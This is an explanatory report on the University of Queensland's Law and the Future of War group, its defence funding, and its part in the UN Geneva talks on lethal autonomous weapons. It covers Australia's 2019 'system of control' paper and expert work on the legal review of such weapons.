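# The Law and the Future of War research group and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

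## The Geneva talks and the Queensland research group

The Law and the Future of War research group is a team of lawyers at the University of Queensland, in Australia, who study how law applies to new military technology. Its members have taken part, in several roles, in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. An autonomous weapon system, or "lethal autonomous weapon system" in the UN talks, can select and engage targets with a significant degree of autonomy. A person switches it on, but no person chooses the particular vehicle or building it hits.

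States hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its bans and restrictions are in attached protocols, each covering particular weapons, such as landmines or blinding lasers. States that want new rules on autonomous weapons can therefore try to add another protocol, and eleven of them proposed a draft "Protocol VI" in 2022.

### Who sits in the room, and who decides

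In 2013 the CCW's states asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and they met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* by Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. At a review conference in 2016, the states replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017.

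Despite its name, the GGE is made up of states rather than individual experts. Every party to the CCW is a member and sends whichever diplomats, officers, scientists or professors it likes. According to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the meetings are also open to other states, international organisations, civil society and academia.

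Campaign groups, research institutes and similar bodies may speak at the GGE. On 27 March 2019 the GGE discussed what, if anything, states should do about autonomous weapons, and these groups had nine of the 48 entries on that day's speaker list for the item. The list comes from *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive page of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

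Outsiders cannot approve or block anything. The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, so a sentence stays in only if no state objects to it. The campaign organisation Article 36 reported in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) that Russia effectively vetoed a short set of substantive points the chair proposed in July 2022. (The organisation shares its name with the treaty article on the legal review of weapons, a state's own check that it can use a new weapon lawfully.) Outsiders can also be excluded when it matters most. On 19 May 2023, the last scheduled day of that year's talks, the meeting ejected observer states, international organisations and civil society at Russia's insistence, as Richard Moyes (2023) of Article 36 reported in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*.

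An academic observer who persuades most delegations achieves little if one holds out, and an argument enters the text only when a state takes it up. In its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the GGE described the usual ways experts take part, which are joining national delegations, sitting on panels at the chair's invitation, holding side events, and answering open calls for contributions. A professor on a national delegation may have more influence than one representing a university, but the public record will seldom show it.

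Since 2024 the GGE has worked on a "rolling text", the chair's evolving draft of elements for an instrument. States have not agreed on whether that instrument would be binding.

### Three duties in humanitarian law

Much of the argument in Geneva concerns international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. In 2018 the GGE affirmed that this law applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. Three duties under this law come up repeatedly.

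Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A gunner may shell an artillery battery but not the apartment block across the road.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Attackers must not strike if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. For example, a commander who could destroy one supply truck only by bombing the crowded market around it must not attack.

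Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take, as far as feasible, to check their targets and spare civilians. For example, a pilot who can destroy a bridge at three in the morning instead of at rush hour, for the same military gain, should do so.

All of these call for judgement about particular circumstances, and autonomy means that judgement has to be made earlier. A commander who launches a weapon that will search an area for an hour has to judge at launch what it may meet at any point in that hour, and the market may fill up in the meantime. This is why so many proposals in Geneva are about limits on time, place and type of target.

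The 2023 session is a good example, and it also shows how the consensus rule affects a text. A draft of the *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) included a rule against using autonomous weapons whose effects in attacks nobody can anticipate and control. It also described the weapons as those that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention. Neither passage is in the version that states adopted, published in French as the *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023). States agreed instead not to use such weapons if they cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which is close to a tautology. They kept a statement that control over these weapons is necessary to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and a list of measures that states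 should take where necessary: limit the types of target, limit how long and how widely the weapon operates, and train the operators.

### The Queensland group and its funding

According to its University of Queensland web page, the Law and the Future of War research group studies how law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" in national and global security. The group focuses on autonomous functions in military platforms, systems and weapons.

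Rain Liivoja, a professor and deputy dean at the university's law school, leads the group. Liivoja studied law at Tartu, in Estonia, took a doctorate in Helsinki, and works on military uses of biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Eve Massingham has been a senior research fellow in the group. Lauren Sanders and Simon McKenzie edit and produce its podcast, also called *Law and the Future of War*. Damian Copeland, who specialises in legal review, was a part-time senior research fellow when Sanders interviewed him for the episode *Legal review of autonomous weapons*. The episode's programme notes recommend a 2017 work by Tim McFarland, another researcher in the group, on the status of autonomous weapon systems under humanitarian law.

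Much of the group's money came from defence. Liivoja's university profile, *Professor Rain Liivoja*, records a grant from the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre for a "Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems" that ran from 2019 to 2024. The Australian Government used the centre to fund research on autonomous systems for its armed forces. In *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems*, an article on the university's website, Liivoja said that the centre supports industry in developing "useful gadgets" for defence. These range from vessels that navigate themselves to weapons that operate without a person pulling the trigger in real time. The lawyers' role was to help ensure that such systems meet legal and ethical standards, so that people could trust both the systems and the defence forces using them. According to the same article, the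 group is in regular contact with Australia's defence, foreign affairs and attorney-general's departments.

Since 2024 the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) has published some of this work. The university's law school published the podcast until July 2024, and APILS has published it since. The defence grant also ended in 2024, but the timing alone is not evidence that one change caused the other. APILS published Copeland and Liivoja's report on a 2025 expert meeting in Geneva. Liivoja is a director of APILS and general editor of its online portal on the legal review of weapons. Liivoja still holds the Queensland professorship, so work from 2024 onwards can carry the name of either institution or both.

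### The record of attendance

The GGE's 2018 report listed two Australian universities among the participants, but not the University of Queensland or Trusted Autonomous Systems. The GGE's *List of participants* (2019) includes both the University of Queensland and Trusted Autonomous Systems for that year's sessions in March and August. The university appears again in the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) and in the 2023 report. The GGE issued no report for 2020 because of the pandemic. It is unconfirmed whether the university sent anyone in 2017, in 2021 or to the sessions since 2024. According to the university, Liivoja travels to UN headquarters in Geneva twice a year to work on legal frameworks for autonomous weapons. The GGE usually holds two sessions a year, so the gaps in the record may not mean that the university was absent.

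Liivoja appears twice on the 2019 list, once for the University of Queensland, as research lead for law and the future of war, and once on Estonia's delegation, as an adviser to the Estonian Ministry of Defence. A biography by HCSS, a Dutch think tank, mentions service on both "governmental and academic delegations" to meetings including the GGE. A reader who knows only that Liivoja works in Australia would probably assume that the government was Australia's rather than Estonia's. Australia sent twelve people in 2019, including diplomats, defence officials and a lawyer from the attorney-general's department, but nobody from the Queensland group.

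The link with the Australian government came later, when Liivoja was a visiting legal fellow at the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade in 2022–2023. Australia co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in the GGE in 2023. The GGE credits the draft to seven governments and no individual, so the fellowship shows that Liivoja had access to the officials who handle such matters, but not that he wrote anything they submitted.

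Trusted Autonomous Systems spoke in Geneva on 27 March 2019, second-last in the debate on policy options. The speaker was almost certainly its chief executive, Jason Scholz. The speaker list gives only "Mr.", but he was the only delegate the centre had registered for the year. The statement came from the Queensland group's funder, and the university is not on the 2019 speaker list.

The GGE's document lists for 2019 to 2023 include no working paper in the Queensland group's name, and the statements from 2019 include none in its name either. The absence of working papers is less significant than it may seem, because in practice states submit them. For the 2023 session, UNODA invited "states wishing to submit a working paper" to send one in. Governments submitted all six papers that year and all ten in 2022.

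Non-governmental bodies also had other ways to contribute to the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes contributions from two of them, the ICT4Peace Foundation and EXEDEC International. Its companion pages for 2020 and 2021 include commentaries from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty. The Queensland group does not appear on any of these pages. It also did not host any of the side events that UNODA listed for 2023, when institutes at Oxford and Cambridge each hosted or co-hosted one. The opening papers of 2024 and 2025 came from states and the GGE's chair.

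The clearest written contribution by the group's people to the UN's work on the CCW is the *Implementation guide for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by Liivoja, Sanders and Penny Saultry, which the UN published in 2025. The guide covers the whole convention and is not a submission to the GGE. Sanders and McKenzie's podcast was already appearing under the APILS name by then, so it is safer to credit the guide to its three authors than to the Queensland group. Still, the UN chose them to explain the treaty in one of its own publications, which is better evidence of their standing in the field than being listed as attendees.

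### Money, uniforms and independence

One concern is that the group's funder had an interest in its conclusions. A centre that exists to develop autonomous systems for the armed forces would rather researchers found that such systems can be lawful than that states should ban them. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, funding can shape which questions researchers take up, and a programme on the law of *trusted* autonomous systems starts from the assumption that such systems will exist.

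Individual careers raise the same worry. When Sanders interviewed Copeland about legal review, Copeland was a serving member of the Australian Defence Force and a director of International Weapons Review, a legal practice that specialises in reviewing new weapons. Such a practice stands to gain if states treat legal review as a main safeguard for autonomous weapons. Liivoja's two entries in the 2019 list raise the worry too, because an academic who also advises a defence ministry at the same talks has two sets of obligations.

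The researchers have been fairly open about these ties. The podcast's programme notes list Copeland's three roles. In an author's note for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Massingham disclosed the group's government funding and added that the views were the author's own and not necessarily those of the Australian Government or any other institution. The podcast also states that speakers give their own views unless they expressly attribute them to an organisation.

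These disclaimers stop readers from mistaking a Queensland researcher's opinion for Australian policy, which is a real risk when the same people train and advise officials. They do not address the worry about funding, because a researcher can sincerely hold a view that the funder was glad to fund.

In the group's defence, researchers learn how militaries test and buy weapons largely by working with them, and a lawyer without that access would have less to tell the GGE. Double roles are also common in Geneva. The 2019 list includes another academic, Merel Ekelhof, both on the Netherlands' delegation and with the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2018, the GGE had encouraged states to bring more experts from different disciplines in their delegations. Liivoja has also long been involved with the Red Cross, which has no stake in selling weapons.

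None of this settles whether money or rank changed a conclusion. A better test is how the group treated the policy of the Australian government, which was funding it. Australia's 2019 paper on its system of control gave the group an opportunity to address that policy.

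## Australia's 2019 paper on its system of control

Australia opposed a ban on autonomous weapons from the GGE's first session. In its statement to that meeting, *LAWS GGE 13-17 November 2017* (2017), the Australian delegation called a "sweeping prohibition" premature, though it also worried that cheap autonomous weapons would spread to armed groups. A year later, in *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018), it still considered a ban "premature at this stage". It said that states had no agreed definition of the weapons and no broad understanding of the technology, and that they disagreed about whether such weapons existed or were viable. The delegation wanted more discussion of how modern militaries exercise human control.

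Four months later Australia supplied an account of its own. Reaching Critical Will lists *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* among the working papers for March 2019, under the number CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2. It followed a 2018 paper on how Australia carries out legal reviews. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence*, quote a 2020 document in which the Australian Defence Force describes both papers as an attempt to show that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for current and envisaged weapons. (Copeland is the legal review specialist from the Queensland group.)

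The paper contributed to the debate over a ban as well as describing procedure. If Australia already controls its weapons at many points under existing law, a new prohibition looks less urgent. Australia itself argued in 2019 that if states upheld their existing obligations, there was no need for a specific ban "at this time".

### Nine stages, from policy to evaluation

The paper's central idea is that people control a weapon through many decisions over its life, and pulling the trigger is only one of them. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), Australia described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with controls in design, development, training and use. Sanders explained the idea with a soldier's rifle in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Even this simple weapon reaches the soldier only after a government has decided to buy it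 and other people have checked that it works, that its use will be lawful and that the soldier knows how to handle it.

Devitt and Copeland name the nine stages. Sanders does not relate the rifle to each stage, but that is easy enough to do.

1. *Legal and policy framework.* The government sets strategic priorities and tells the armed forces what to acquire, in documents such as white papers and strategic reviews. Here it directs the army to buy this rifle.
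2. *Design and development.* Engineers build the weapon to meet the army's requirements. On a rifle they might check the safety catch and the accuracy of the barrel.
3. *Testing, evaluation and review.* Testers confirm that the rifle performs as the army expects, for example that it hits a target at a certain distance often enough. Lawyers decide whether a weapon that performs like this is lawful in its expected use, which is the legal review.
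4. *Acceptance, training and certification.* The army takes the rifle into service. Soldiers might qualify on it by showing that they can operate it and know its limitations.
5. *Pre-deployment selection.* Commanders choose weapons for a particular operation. They might decide that rifles suit a peacekeeping patrol and mortars do not.
6. *Weapon use parameters.* Limits apply to how troops may use the chosen weapon, perhaps a shorter maximum range near houses.
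7. *Pre-deployment certification and training.* Soldiers might train again before they leave, this time for the conditions they are about to meet.
8. *Strategic and military controls for the use of force.* Rules of engagement and targeting directives lay down when, and against whom, the soldier may fire.
9. *After-action evaluation.* The armed forces examine what happened and pass the lessons back.

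The ninth stage, evaluation, turns the sequence into a loop. Sanders describes it as connecting to all the other stages, so a lesson can be applied wherever it is useful. If soldiers on patrol kept hitting things behind their targets, the army could tighten the rules on firing in towns, change the training or ask for different ammunition. The army might change a rule in a day, but a new design might take years, and a weapon can take decades to get from conception to deployment.

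With an autonomous weapon, the early stages have to provide more of the control, because there is no soldier at the end who can hold fire. Sanders gives the example of proportionality. Nobody can reduce it to a calculation and program that in advance, but people can program a limit that blocks strikes where the weapon cannot adequately assess the military advantage and the harm to civilians. A commander might confine a drone to a stretch of empty desert, and its software might make it break off if anything unexpected came within the blast radius. The drone would then be unable to fire in situations where it would have to weigh a target against bystanders.

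Sanders concludes from this that the law does not always require direct human control at the moment of attack. With the right design choices and controls on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes without human intervention after the decision to deploy it.

That strong claim holds only as far as people have foreseen the circumstances. A limit written for empty desert is little help if refugees cross the desert in vehicles that the sensors misclassify as army trucks.

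### Sanders's assessment

Sanders served for several decades in the Australian Army, as a signals officer and then a legal officer, and wrote the assessment, which is favourable on the whole, in a personal capacity. Many governments have published principles for responsible military AI, and engineers have technical standards for measuring performance, but little connects the two. Sanders thinks the system of control could connect them, and calls it a "useful scaffold" to which Australia must now add legal standards.

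The scaffold describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so it takes little effort to follow and the people who have to apply it understand it readily. For the same reason, a military could adopt it superficially, relabelling its existing procedures and putting no resources into the particular problems of autonomy. Sanders acknowledges that the approach is "nothing novel".

Legal checks spread over a weapon's whole life also cover every part of its use, which a single check at the moment of firing could not. But they spread responsibility too. If a drone destroys a bus full of civilians, the designers can point to the testers who passed it, the testers to the commander who chose the area, and the commander to the certificate. Sanders wants the system to allocate responsibilities clearly, so that nobody can treat legal compliance as someone else's problem. She adds that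 critics could raise the same objection to most modern military processes.

The missing legal standards look like the most serious problem. Testers can count how often a bullet hits its target at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, they also have to judge whether the software identifies objects reliably enough from its sensor data, and whether it will abort when something else comes too close. Suppose a drone tells a tank from a bus 98 times in 100 trials. The legal reviewer can't determine from the names or order of the nine stages whether 98 is enough, or whether a score that is acceptable at sea is also acceptable in a city. In Sanders's view, a state has to settle this as a matter of policy, by deciding how much legal risk it accepts, and states have barely explored the question even for ordinary weapons.

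The controls also have to work together. If reviewers approve a drone only for use on the open sea, that restriction must still bind the officer who writes the rules of engagement ten years later. Sanders expects rules of engagement for weapons with AI to need much more detail than those for weapons without it. Sanders also doubts that engineering alone can ensure operators understand a weapon's limits when they use it in a situation nobody has tried before.

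People from the Australian government, universities and the defence industry had come to a similar view at a recent University of Queensland conference. By Sanders's account, they found the system a useful "strawman" for thinking about human control but wanted more detail. They wanted it to specify what standards the machine must meet, how the checks at different stages affect each other, and which legal judgements depend so heavily on context that people have to make them in real time. The last point drew on the lawyer Jeroen van den Boogaard's argument that the important question is which decisions states should not delegate to algorithms.

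Sanders does not report who said what at the conference, so it would be wrong to treat the request for more detail as the government's position. But officials attended, and the request was not simply a complaint from outsiders.

These gaps weaken Australia's use of the paper in Geneva. The nine layers of checks give a military many points at which to apply existing law, but they do not show that existing law settles the questions that arise at those points. Sanders does not draw this conclusion, and asks Australia to fill the gaps itself.

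All of this analysis came after the paper. There is no evidence that the Queensland group helped to draft the paper, though its members could have spoken informally with an official. Neither Sanders nor Devitt and Copeland credit the group with any part in writing it, and nobody from the group was on Australia's delegation that year.

### Australia's position after 2019

In 2018 Australia objected that states could not define the weapons, but it later became more willing to write rules down. In 2022 it joined the United States and four other countries in a paper on principles and good practices. In 2023 it co-sponsored the draft articles, which set out prohibitions and other measures based on existing humanitarian law. The change was smaller than the word "prohibitions" suggests, because a country can support articles based on existing law without conceding that the law is inadequate.

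In a paper to the CCW's annual meeting in November 2023, Australia (2023) asked for a strong mandate so that the GGE could intensify its work. The following month Australia voted for General Assembly resolution 78/241, which asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. The vote did not commit Australia to a treaty. RAND Australia, a research organisation, told a parliamentary inquiry that the resolution simply called for more discussion and review.

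Two years later Australia (2025) complained of "obstructionist tactics" after the CCW's annual meeting shrank to one day. It praised the Dutch chair of the GGE and promised to do its utmost for a successful outcome, without saying whether that outcome should be binding. In both papers it defended the right of observers to take part, a position that directly helps a university research group.

Australia's view of the rolling text is harder to establish, although only five countries spoke more often at the March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By early September, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the text, but it is unconfirmed whether Australia was one of them. The Review Conference that November extended the GGE's work to 2028 without agreeing to negotiate a protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず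 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. It is also unclear what Australia said there.

### Criticism in Australia

Devitt and Copeland recount that in 2015, before the GGE existed, a Senate committee was not convinced that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons. It recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate them.

SafeGround, an Australian member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wants much more than the system of control. In *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020), it noted that the government called a ban premature while acknowledging considerable risks. Before the CCW's 2021 review conference, it argued in *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* that Australia had an ethical obligation to support a binding instrument. This would prohibit weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control,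 and weapons that target human beings. In *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), SafeGround argued that the Department of Defence's work on ethics misses the core problem and that Australia must rule out fully autonomous weapons. The system of control's extra checks before launch do little to answer the objection that a machine should never select a person to kill.

The Australian Human Rights Commission concentrated on the safeguards in *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024), pointing out that states do not have to publish their legal reviews and that nothing forces them to carry one out. The commission also argued that AI will never be able to apply the proportionality rule because it does not understand the value of human life.

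Sanders's programmed limit partly addresses the point about proportionality, because it keeps the weapon from being used in cases that require a judgement about proportionality. It would not satisfy the commission, which wants to prohibit lethal systems that operate without an informed human in the loop.

The closest thing to a government answer is the Department of Defence's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry that reported in November 2024 (Parliament of Australia, *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022-23*, 2024). According to the report's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the department argued that autonomous weapons could save lives and that existing law already regulates them. It said that a "system of controls" applies to all its technologies, and promised not to deploy a weapon that it could not use lawfully. This does not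 answer the commission's complaint that outsiders cannot check, but the committee still found the case for existing law persuasive.

A later committee asked the government to ensure that its rules for autonomous systems are fit for purpose. In *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the committee acknowledged that it had received limited evidence of how the department complies with international policy, but it was satisfied that the armed forces meet their obligations. By then Australia was spending A$1.7 billion on a fleet of Ghost Sharks, autonomous undersea vehicles that can strike targets. An air force commander told the committee that a person is always in control of the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft. For that aircraft at least, current practice is therefore more cautious than Sanders thinks the law requires.

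The Queensland group also gave evidence to the 2024 inquiry and largely agreed with the government on the law. Liivoja told the committee that existing humanitarian law can in principle deal with new technologies, though many rules may need fresh interpretation. If an autonomous weapon did something unlawful and no individual had the intent that a criminal conviction requires, the state that chose to use it would still be responsible. The committee agreed on state responsibility. Sanders, appearing in a private capacity, said that testing, training and an understanding of the systems' limitations could reduce many of the risks.

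The group was much harsher about policy. Its submission called the department's policy management of AI "confused and convoluted", according to the Parliament of Australia. It asked for more public consultation and more openness about who is responsible for the policy. It also proposed that the department and Australia's allies take a more proactive stance on regulating autonomous weapons, which goes further than telling Parliament that existing law already covers them.

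This is fairly good evidence against the worry that defence money had bought the group's silence. It is weaker evidence about the group's starting assumptions, because a lawyer can find the policy muddled and still assume that Australia may field these weapons. In the assessment of the system of control, Sanders takes no position on SafeGround's demand for a binding instrument or on the joint papers that Australia sponsored in 2022 and 2023.

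## The study of states' submissions and the meetings on legal review

The Queensland group's most direct work on the Geneva talks concerned legal review, which is part of the third stage of Australia's system of control. Rosie Cavdarski, Lauren Sanders and Rain Liivoja collected what states had told the GGE over ten years about legal reviews. The Australian Defence Force then used their report to run a meeting of experts from governments, universities and industry.

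### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. When a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify how to make that determination.

Some military powers, including the United States and Israel, never joined the protocol. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, write that these two states review their weapons as a matter of national policy, without conceding that the law obliges them to. (Netta Goussac is a lawyer who has co-written several reports with the Queensland group.) Goussac and Liivoja argue that such states still have a duty to review military AI, because Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions commits states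 to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. A state that fields military AI without checking it, they reason, has skipped a reasonable step towards preventing violations.

Damian Copeland described the usual four-step method of legal review in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), a set of articles from a law centre at West Point, the US military academy. The reviewer first decides whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, then looks for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts it. If there is none, the reviewer checks it against the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Finally, the reviewer considers national policy, which can be stricter than the law.

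An ordinary heavy machine gun passes legal review without much trouble. The reviewer does not consider whether the gunner might shoot a soldier who is surrendering, because the gunner and the state are responsible for that. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that if an army puts the same gun on a machine that defends itself with no gunner, the reviewer has to examine in detail the rules on surrender, distinction and precautions. Without a gunner to apply those rules, the weapon itself has to work in a way that complies with them.

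### Smoke, tyres and trade secrets

How well an autonomous weapon complies with the law depends on where it is used. Sanders and Copeland imagine a drone that can recognise a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres in clear air, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer has to approve such a drone with conditions, because a plain yes or no would be useless.

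Testing also reveals less about an AI system than about a gun. Goussac and Liivoja note that nobody may be able to inspect how an AI system reaches its output, and that it can fail when conditions differ from its training data. An enemy who tampers with that data can make the system misclassify targets in ways that normal tests would miss. Much of the information a reviewer needs belongs to the manufacturer, which may treat it as a trade secret.

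A weapon's software may change after its legal review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium where participants discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. The opposing army then has to update its targeting software, perhaps within hours. If every update needs a full review, the army has to fight in the meantime with weapons that can't recognise the tanks, but if updates need no review, it may use targeting software that no lawyer has examined.

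The German research institute GIGA has concluded that machine learning during deployment makes earlier reviews meaningless. Sanders and Copeland propose continued reviews. Lawyers in the field could assess small operational changes, while a change as large as the introduction of machine learning might go back to the strategic level of government. This is a decent approach to updates that people write and install, because somebody can stop and check them, but a poor one for a weapon that retrains itself halfway through a mission. A prohibition looks more useful than a review for such a weapon, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains something close to one in its provision that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention.

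### Copeland's functional approach

The University of Queensland's list of publications includes a 2022 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders on what reviews can achieve, *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*. Two of the three had already argued in 2020 that a review done properly can stop a state from using a weapon that is unlawful in itself, and can restrict a weapon that is reliable only in some circumstances. They did not think the traditional method was enough to do this for autonomous weapons.

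Copeland proposes adding a "functional review" step that concentrates on the software and the targeting tasks it performs. For a drone that is supposed to find and attack artillery, the reviewer identifies the tasks that humanitarian law regulates, such as telling a howitzer from a tractor. For each task, the reviewer needs to know how well the drone must perform, in what surroundings, and how well it actually performs there. The reviewer also works out how much human control would make the task lawful and who is responsible for it. Testers then run the drone through realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. If it passes the tests in open farmland but fails in a village, the state could confine it to farmland or require a person to confirm each target elsewhere.

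Sanders and Copeland suggested recording all this in a matrix. One line might cover the drone's ability to distinguish one kind of target from civilian objects, with entries for light, distance, obscured views and open or built-up ground. Engineers could also use it to see what they still had to fix.

The review also continues through the weapon's life, and Copeland divides it into three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell designers what the law requires. In the determinative stage, they decide whether the weapon is lawful. In the governance stage, they monitor it in service.

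The method still needs a threshold for acceptable performance. Sanders and Copeland cite *Galić*, a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in which the judges required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful. A state might demand more from a machine, for ethical reasons or as policy. Neither the functional approach nor the system of control specifies how much more, but reviewers can at least use the functional approach to identify which tasks need a numerical threshold.

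In March 2024 Copeland reported that the Australian Defence Force had revised its internal guide to legal reviews. A new part for emerging technology used the functional step, and the force planned to trial it over the next 12 to 24 months. The outcome is unconfirmed. The revision is the clearest case of an idea from the group's circle entering military practice, but Copeland, an army colonel, was by then the force's director of operations and international law, and his military role may have had more to do with it than his university research. When APILS launched Copeland's book on the approach that November, Australia's ambassador for arms control gave the opening remarks, according to Law and the Future of War's *A functional approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

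### Ten years of submissions

Liivoja recounted in an article for the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* that, in the early GGE, the governments that talked most about legal reviews tended to oppose any binding measure, which made those that wanted prohibitions suspicious of reviews. States nevertheless endorsed a guiding principle on reviews in 2019. It copies most of Article 36 but refers to "States' obligations under international law", so that countries outside Additional Protocol I could accept it. A few governments also gave the GGE detailed working papers on reviews. Liivoja names Argentina; Australia, whose 2018 paper explained its own review process; and the Netherlands and Switzerland, which wrote one together.

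Cavdarski, Sanders and Liivoja went through all the written submissions that states made between 2013 and 2023, and some from other participants such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Sanders and Cavdarski summarised the results in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). They found that positions on legal reviews had barely developed in a decade. They sorted the material into six themes:

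- the nature of the obligation to carry out reviews
- the standards for reviewing autonomous weapons
- how reviews relate to other forms of regulation
- transparency and the sharing of information
- which modifications to a weapon call for another review
- the independence of the reviewers

From these they drew 18 more practical points for discussion.

Close allies differ on whether the law obliges them to review weapons. Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I and reviews weapons because Article 36 requires it, while the United States reviews them as a matter of policy. The two may run similar reviews, but an American government could drop the policy without, in its own view, breaking the law.

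The gap between states on review standards is partly due to money. Australia has a specialised guide and lawyers who work almost entirely on reviews. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) told the GGE that it agreed reviews were important, but that reviewing autonomous weapons would take considerable staff and funds, including technical, medical, legal and operational experts, and that more sophisticated weapons would need frequent reviews. Sri Lanka could therefore be unable to afford a demanding international standard that Australia already meets.

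The group published two versions of the study in 2023. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* page lists version 1.0 as a report on "weapons reviews" and version 2.0 as one on "legal reviews". The newer term fits Article 36 better, since the article covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. It is unconfirmed whether version 2.0 changed anything of substance.

### From Sydney to Geneva

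The Australian Defence Force held the first expert meeting in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023, and version 1.0 served as its discussion document. State representatives, academics and people from industry expanded the 18 points into 30 "elements of possible good practice". The Queensland group published these as an annex to the meeting's report, which Goussac, Natalia Jevglevskaja, Liivoja and Sanders wrote.

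The participants set aside the question of whether there should be a treaty, reasoning that states would need reviews either way. Much of their discussion was about where a review begins and ends. An autonomous function may be spread over several connected systems, and the reviewer has to decide which of them to examine. If the surroundings change during a deployment, it is unclear whether the original reviewer should look again or the commander's legal adviser should deal with it. The participants also considered whether some problems attributed to autonomous weapons apply to weapons in general. According to *I, Killer Robot*, an article in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian policy institute, the meeting concluded that more transparency and information sharing were key to getting all states to conduct reviews.

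The 30 elements were tentative, hence the word "possible" in their title. A year later, Sanders and Cavdarski called the list "still nascent" and hoped that it would carry more weight as more states joined in. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI had used the format earlier, when it held a seminar for states and identified "elements of possible best practice" for reviewing autonomous features.

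The defence force's Directorate of Operations and International Law convened the second meeting in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024, and its head, Copeland, chaired it. Experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Government experts spent the first day explaining their national practices. Later discussion included shared definitions, the security of the weapons and the role of industry. Renato Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja, Jevglevskaja and Goussac wrote the report, which is summarised in *Weapons* (2024), a post on an Australian law blog. They reported that legal review remained "far from universal" and left further work on the elements to a separate document.

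On 10–11 March 2025 the meeting moved to the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. According to Copeland and Liivoja's report *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), the Australian Government convened it with APILS. Governments again presented their practices, and participants also discussed how the ICRC, civil society and academics were helping. The aim was still for states to share practices voluntarily, and there is no sign that participants agreed on a common standard. It is unconfirmed which states attended.

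The Australian government, then, convened all three meetings. The Queensland researchers supplied the starting document for the first and wrote or co-wrote the reports.

### Traces in the GGE's texts

The group's Version 1.0 shaped the agenda in Sydney, and the 30 elements grew out of its 18 points. Australia then put the meetings on the GGE's official record by submitting a working paper on 23 August 2024, which UNODA lists as *The Australian Expert Meetings on the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

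It is much harder to say whether any of this changed what the GGE wrote, though the timing makes it possible. The GGE met on 6–10 March 2023, the Sydney meeting followed at the end of that month, and the GGE adopted its report at the session of 15–19 May. Liivoja quotes in full the report's paragraph on legal reviews. In it, the GGE wrote that reviewers must seek to assess whether an autonomous weapon is capable of lawful use, and should consider its technical performance, intended use, and possible tasks and types of target. The GGE added that states could improve their assessments by exchanging best practices.

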